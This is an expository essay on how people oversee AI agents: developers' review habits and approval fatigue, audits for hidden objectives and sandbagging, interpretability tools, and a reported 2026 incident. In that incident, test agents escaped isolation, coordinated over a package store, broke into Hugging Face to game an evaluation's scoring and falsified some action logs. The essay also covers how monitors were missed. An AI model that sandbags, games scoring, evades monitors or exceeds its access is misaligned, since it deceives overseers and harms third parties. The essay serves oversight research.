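Studies of developers' everyday work can show what developers check but usually not what they miss, because nobody plants defects in that work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 mostly experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

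These developers put much of their effort into instructing the agent, agreeing on a plan with it and reviewing the finished code. They rarely watched it work. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and those who opened the reasoning text or action log usually just skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the agent's tasks were small and quickly finished. Developers noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run, and some found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it partway through.

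When reviewing code, developers skimmed instead of reading everything, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and assumed that the agent had followed its plan. In areas they did not know well, they often trusted the agent because they could not judge its work. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier.

Developers who treat passing tests as proof that code is correct can miss defects. In the laboratory experiment, every silent defect had passed the required checks. Trusting the plan is also risky, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's final report may resemble the plan even when its work did not.

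The developers had understandable reasons for these shortcuts. Agents produced a lot of code, and developers found it harder to read than their own. Each time they asked for a correction, they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else. They also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

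*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. At that rate, reading every line would take up much of the week. The paper also cites an experiment in which agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. Not taking the time to understand the code may therefore save less time than it seems to, because programmers have to do some of that work later.

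### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A coding agent can do harm without leaving a trace in the code it writes, for example by reading a file of passwords. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they check both the code and the agent's actions. Only 20 per cent said they log or audit the actions, while 56 per cent said they inspect a display of the code changes and 63 per cent said they compare the result with the requirements.

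About half the developers said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61 per cent also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so developers who review code carefully may be no more careful about actions. This measure is rather broad because it covers seven types of action, some of them usually harmless. Thirty-six per cent of developers often approved internet access and connected tools without close review, the highest share for any type of action, and 21 per cent did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

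Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't aware of one. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, developers who inspected code changes reported more care with several dangerous types of action.

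Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a poor approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned stopping a risky command. These are problems that developers noticed, and half of the developers also said that problems were hard to spot in plausible-looking code. 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agent.

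In the survey, 57 per cent said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, which seems to conflict with the earlier interviews. Some respondents may have counted an occasional glance as watching, or practices may have changed in the year since the interviews. The survey evidence is also limited, since the researchers did not aim for a representative sample and had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, most because people had answered too quickly.

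Records of real sessions avoid some of these problems and suggest that many developers are demanding users. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorts sessions by how the user behaved. In the most common type, the user keeps the same goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites another analysis of 6,000 sessions, in which developers kept only 44 per cent of the agents' code in the final version. They may have discarded the rest because it was faulty or because they changed their minds. Neither finding shows how many silent defects remained in the code they kept.

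### A right answer from the wrong method

Scientists have an additional reason to look beyond an agent's output, because a correct number is not good evidence if the method that produced it is wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well coding agents perform routine research tasks. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of developers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

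One task used recordings of fruit flies moving while a light turned on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Instead, it used only one fly. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic test. The scientists found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

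Here, extra access clearly revealed something that the output could not. A scientist who saw only the answer would have had no reason to reject it, even though another set of flies might have given a badly wrong result.

The same laboratory used plots to check whether an analysis made sense. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines showing their positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, the scientist knows at once that something is wrong. But the lead researcher described an error that such a plot may not show. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, it can attach every label to the wrong video frame, even though the code runs normally and the plot looks plausible.

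Finding such an error in an agent's records can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The biologists were willing to examine the records because their job was to evaluate the agents. A scientist who only wanted the flies' average speed might have accepted the answer without checking the records.

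### Approvals and interruptions

Companies that make coding agents can see what users do as well as what they report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its own coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (periods of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions.

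Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful monitoring. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). They may also have interrupted more because they were attempting harder tasks. Like the reasons developers gave in the survey, these figures cover only the problems that users noticed.

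In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic system would review actions by default for many users. To support the change, it reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But the contrast fits the interview finding that developers worked hard on plans and paid less attention to how the agent carried them out.

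The company also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study through a research vendor, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The automatic system blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and these results support that concern. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not fully explain the drop, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

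The testers also had less to lose than most developers because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have approved commands they would have refused on a computer holding their own files. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the automatic system would have blocked. A company deciding between the two would need both numbers, since developers may switch the system off if false alarms block too much of their work. Even under the old arrangement, 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled.

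## Auditing teams with different access to the same language model

Programmers usually check one piece of work at a time, whereas auditors try to find out how a model tends to behave, including in situations nobody has tried yet. Auditors often have days instead of seconds, and some also get the model's weights or training data. An auditor of the invoice agent, for example, would want to know whether the underlying model tends to alter records so that a check will pass.

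Researchers can measure what access adds by hiding a problem in a model and giving teams different kinds of access to the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to pursue a hidden objective involving reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of the four found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

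This comparison can't show how much the internals helped. Only one team worked at the lowest access level, so its result could reflect its members' skill or luck as much as its access. Teams that received the weights also received the training data. They could find the objective in the model's behaviour, in the training data or in features extracted from the internals, so their success would not show which of these they needed. The training data may well have been the easiest source to use, since people can search documents with ordinary software. Separating the effects would take several teams at each access level, including some with the weights but no training data and some with the training data but no weights.

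### How internals reach a person

A model's weights and activations are very long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, so auditors use tools that turn them into a label, a score or a sentence.

A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's activations at one point in a text into a small number of active features, each with a short label, usually written by software. These labels can mislead. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) looked at which features were most active while an ordinary model took capability tests. The top feature's label was about explaining why the assistant could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. An auditor who saw that label might have concluded that the model was holding back.

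A probe scores a model's activations, for example on how dishonest they look. To interpret the score, the auditor needs to know what score an honest model would get, which depends on the texts she uses for comparison.

Two newer tools describe a model's activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as which concepts they represent at a certain word. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations without needing a question. Sentences are the easiest output to read, but *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) notes that such tools are prone to confabulation, meaning that they produce plausible statements with no basis in the activations.

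An auditor with "access to internals" therefore works from what these tools report. Few researchers have tested whether these reports help people understand a model better. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool meant to make such analyses easier to follow, but its user study collected only subjective ratings from short sessions. As with SART, good ratings might reflect only how well informed people felt.

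### Finding models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners included sound models as well as faulty ones in an audit so they could also measure false alarms. Taylor and colleagues gave a team of three or four people five language models, along with the models' scores on several capability tests. Two of the models were sandbagging, which means performing worse than they could. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak did it only on computer-security exercises.

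In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Actual behaviour | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
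| Oak | Sandbagged on security exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team was right about only one model, and Cedar was the only one they would have deployed. After the second phase, they were right about two. They had caught one of the two sandbagging models each time, though not the same one, and the number of false alarms had fallen from three to two. (The percentages are a poor guide to the team's calibration, because the rules for winning encouraged them to exaggerate.)

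Training works as a test because a model that is hiding an ability may improve dramatically after seeing a single correct answer. The team caught Cedar this way. They did not have time to train Oak on a security exercise, so they trained it on other tasks and looked for an improvement on the security ones. They found none and wrongly concluded that Oak was probably sound, so the additional access led them to abandon a correct suspicion.

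After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one security exercise, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. They believe this result would have convinced the team. They also think the team would have cleared Yew with more time. Baobab would have remained difficult because it was sound but still improved by 10 points on science questions after training.

The probes are the clearest case in which people had useful information from internals and did not act on it. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the team could not tell whether the probes were detecting deception or something else, and in two other models the scores rose sharply in response to harmless habits, such as using double negatives. The team relied mainly on prompting instead, which misled them. Their caution was reasonable, because they learned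 only after the game that the probes were right about Cedar.

The team also had expectations that no level of access could correct. Yew was a weak model padded to look larger, and the team had the unpadded original as a trusted reference. The rules did not allow the team to work out where each model came from. They expected Yew to be more capable than the reference and became suspicious when it wasn't.

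A single small team did both phases, so the second phase added time as well as access. The results also depend heavily on the models. In an earlier trial, the models were much easier to tell apart. With only transcripts, prompts and 40 person-hours, the team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms about three sound ones.

### AI investigators with extra tools

AuditBench replaces the human team with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the same audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another AI system judged whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers ran this audit 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

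The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools did not use the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues had a second AI system write many varied prompts, ran all of them on the model and gave the investigator the results. The investigator succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs when the model had to continue the prompts as plain text, and in 53.2 per cent when the prompts made the model write the user's next message.

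Tools based on internals helped less, and only with the models that were easiest to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had less thorough training against confessing. The average success rate on them rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with tools based on internals. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. The investigator did slightly worse with the tools than without them on models with more thorough training against confessing.

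Some tools had large effects that don't show up in the averages. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it also found it in 15 runs with a good set of prompts. For a model that gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, none of the tools based on internals helped, but the investigator found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs when it made the model write users' messages.

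Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the investigator finds the "tool-to-agent gap". One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Some programmers similarly produced evidence of a defect but misread it. Some tools also led the investigator to pursue false leads and miss behaviours that it would otherwise have found.

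These results may not apply to people. A human expert might have known what to do with the programming features, and a person with one afternoon might have found the volume of output harder to handle than an AI agent did. The success rates are also generous, because an overseer with one right guess among ten doesn't yet know what the model does. Even so, the benchmark gives good reason to doubt that tools for reading internals necessarily improve audits.

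### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may make internals look more useful than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes and oddities that models produced on their own. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 explained a program containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had misled it.

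The researchers then tested simulatability by having an AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and predict whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

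This is a much cleaner test of what internals add than the audit by Marks and colleagues, because every condition included the same conversation and differed only in the tools. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a similar design, in which an AI auditor tries to discover a model's secret and only the information from its tools varies.

The tools' outputs usually included both the prompt detail and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. Among the edits that changed a behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included a cause for only 0.6 per cent. An investigator would still have had to work out that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake.

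Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tool do better on planted behaviours than on natural mistakes because narrow training can leave a concept active in the model even when it is unrelated to the conversation. An auditor can then look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is already in the conversation, so finding it in the activations adds little. If they are right, audits of planted secrets will tend to overestimate what internals reveal about ordinary models.

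But the study tested only behaviours whose causes the researchers could find by editing the prompt. Internals may be more valuable when no such check exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. The predictors also could read activations but not change them to see what happened. The results therefore count only against three tools for reading activations.

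### A better detector does not mean better understanding

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports more success with a different approach, which trains Qwen3.6-27B to play a second role called the observer. The observer answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. Because the two roles share weights, the observer can use the computation that produced the assistant's answer. For example, an overseer can ask the observer whether the assistant ran the code it claimed to have run.

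The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. They measured its performance with the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing). These are the average scores when each method answered without reasoning first:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
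| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

Two outside models trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helped. It probably did, but the comparison is imperfect because both models also did worse than the outside model that had read transcripts without this training. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in smaller models. A model trained to predict another model's behaviour did as well as the model trained to predict its own.

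The AUROC of 0.907 measures only the observer's scores. No human overseer took part in the reported comparisons, so they don't show how well a person would understand those scores. The researchers also didn't check whether the observer's longer answers were accurate, although a person would read those answers to find out what had happened.

The high score also depends on the researchers' having calculated it from the probabilities that the observer assigned to each possible answer. When the observer instead reasoned in words and then stated a probability, its AUROC was 0.823, almost the same as the 0.822 for an outside model reading transcripts. The researchers think most of the drop occurred because stated probabilities are cruder. Even if they are right, the observer had little advantage when it answered in the form that is easiest for people to use.

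A person must also decide what score is high enough to act on. If the scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, a detector with an AUROC of 0.907 could catch about 72 per cent of bad cases while flagging 10 per cent of good ones. As with the imaginary log viewer, most of its flags would be false alarms if only 1 per cent of invoices were bad. The accounts supervisor might make better decisions by holding every flagged invoice, but she would not learn from the flags that the agent had edited the orders, why it had done so or what it would do tomorrow. A researcher would have to ask her about these things to find out whether the observer improved her awareness.

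### The argument over black-box audits

Whether auditors should have access to a model's internals is partly a legal and commercial question. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see more than a model's outputs. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors who find no fault can't conclude that there is none. They also can't tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter around it, which matters if someone later removes the filter.

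Auditors with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of relying on trial and error. They can also fine-tune the model to look for dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents, training data and the developer's own test results to help them decide where to look.

They give the example of an auditor who worries that a model will tell conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Test conversations can reveal cases of this but can't rule it out. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to them. The argument is sound in principle, but a classifier could also fail because the auditor built it poorly. And a classifier that worked wouldn't prove that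 the model panders, since the model might represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers.

While lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results show how the system would actually behave, and examines when auditors need more.

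The later experiments partly support Casper and colleagues, who count fine-tuning as white-box access, because fine-tuning allowed the human team to catch Cedar. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples can reveal hidden behaviours in controlled settings, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. Nobody has yet compared this method with others. But an auditor can fine-tune a model without seeing inside it, and some developers have sold fine-tuning as a service without releasing the weights. A finding that white-box access helped may therefore provide no evidence about the value of reading internals.

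Casper and colleagues describe deeper access as "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. They accept much of the main objection to their argument, which is that access adds little without time, tools and expertise. Auditors also need computing power and people who know how to work with advanced models, and the available tools don't yet meet their needs. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that the evaluation group METR could have found more concerning behaviour in one of its audits if Anthropic had known more about METR's approach and given more technical help. But an auditor who depends on the developer's engineers may become less independent.

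The team auditing Cedar and Oak had an average of 48 person-hours per model but ran out of time for the training that would probably have exposed Oak. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle several times before an AI agent could use it. Few auditors could do that work from scratch during an audit.

Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state what access the auditors had and what methods they used. The reports should also give the hours spent and the tests the auditors didn't have time to run. A regulator who reads only that auditors "had access to the weights" can't tell whether they used a probe or trusted what it showed.

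## Incidents of 2026 that overseers learned of late

Unlike auditors, overseers may not suspect that there is anything to find. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to realize that its agents were probably responsible.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through a particular weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a store of software packages as a message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

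According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. A day later, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI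 found out.

Before the two companies shared their findings, each had evidence that pointed to the other. In transcripts at OpenAI, the agents discussed Hugging Face at length, and Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had drawn any conclusion from that name by then.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's report contains examples of both failures.

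| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
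| 5 July | Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access to the package store | They rebuilt the store and blocked the routes they knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff had heard about the attack on Hugging Face | They asked whether it affected OpenAI's data |

On 27 June, the responders had looked at the information, so the failure was in how they interpreted it. OpenAI does not explain the decision to let the run continue. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computer systems, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The decision is also hard to judge without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

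In early July, the responders addressed how the agents had got in but not why they kept trying. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after tests resumed. OpenAI later worked out that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible, and when agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat.

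Anyone who knew this on 6 July could have predicted that the agents would look for another route. The responders had dealt with the intrusion without understanding its cause. The accounts supervisor would be doing the same if she held the six payments without finding out why the agent had edited the orders.

### Records that nobody seems to have read

The agents' reasoning text could have revealed an attack on another company, but the test's scores could not, because they measured whether an agent had solved its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized that their actions were out of bounds but rarely reasoned about hiding them from people.

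OpenAI had AI monitors that read reasoning text, but it used them mainly to monitor its employees' use of coding agents rather than research and testing. It reports no alert between 5 and 19 July and does not say whether any employee opened one of these transcripts during the attack. On the available evidence, the main failure from 8 July onward was that information went unread.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack, and it does not report how often the monitoring raises false alarms. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and no one acted on the alert of 27 June.

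A new rule addresses that problem more directly. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Staff therefore need less evidence to stop a run, so they will probably also interrupt more harmless ones.

Overseers could not rely on the agents to report each other either. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to. One reasoned that there was no user to notify.

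### How long the records take to read

Reading the 70,000 messages and files at an average of 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. At 10 seconds each, it would take about five working weeks. The 30-second average is an assumption and is probably too low, because about 6,000 of the items were files, many of them compressed archives, and the messages were dense strings of abbreviations.

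The transcripts are far longer. Wijk and colleagues say they often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one transcript would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. All 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 32 years of full-time work.

A single reader would have fallen behind almost at once. In the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, which would take about ten hours to read at 30 seconds each. Keeping up with all the messages and files until the end of 13 July would have required about five people reading at any time, or 15 people on eight-hour shifts. A large company could have managed that, but keeping up with the transcripts would have required hundreds of readers at a time.

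OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, so a single message from one to another was enough to show that the isolation had failed. Responders already knew about a message board on 27 June, so the volume of records does little to excuse the decision made that day. The volume is a much better explanation of why investigators took weeks to understand what the agents had been doing.

Grouping related records reduces the reading. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. At 30 seconds per item, reading the clusters would take 52 hours, compared with 147 for the individual actions, if the clusters were sound and nobody needed to look inside them.

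### What the investigators understood only later

On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. They soon received 200 more transcripts and a fuller copy, but still could not draw confident conclusions after the visit. During their second visit, they began tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them, and found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30 per cent. They could not reconstruct the agents' large joint projects until the third visit, when they received a nearly complete set of transcripts.

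They had the records but still misread some of them. They first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

They also found on that visit that agents had falsified some records of their own actions, in at least 96 transcripts. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases. Someone reading only the action log might have believed these entries, but some agents described the tests openly in their reasoning text, so comparing the two records could have exposed the mismatch.

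The agents' motive is still not entirely clear. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could fool it. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60 per cent as mainly trying to understand or reach the scoring system, and about 30 per cent as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. The motive matters for projection because agents looking for solutions might attack different targets next than agents looking for the scoring code.

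The investigators could read so much in six days only because they gave most of it to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. Like the tools that auditors use to translate a model's internals, these agents made mistakes that were hard to catch. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's software but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious or deceptive. The investigators were using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, so they also could not rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them.

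They had no mandate to examine OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They themselves say that the agreed period began on 26 June, but that almost all their records dated from 7 July or later. The history of the earlier warnings therefore depends largely on what OpenAI told them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

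Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only one event, chosen because it went badly. No similar group of agents ran under closer monitoring at the same time, so nobody can measure how much sooner better access or more reading would have revealed the attack. People who know the outcome also find the relevant messages much more easily than someone reading them on 9 July would have.

### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

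In a case involving an Australian Medicare portal, the access reportedly took place on 18 June, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September. By these dates, OpenAI took at least 44 days to become aware of the access, compared with nine in the Hugging Face case. The government found out between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did.

The dates alone do not show whether OpenAI had no record of the access before August, had one that nobody read, or had one that somebody misunderstood. OpenAI already knew of the access during the second delay, so better monitoring there could have shortened only the first. If the government had no other sign of the access, it lacked the information for all 84 days. Hugging Face depended less on OpenAI because it had detected the intrusion in its own systems.
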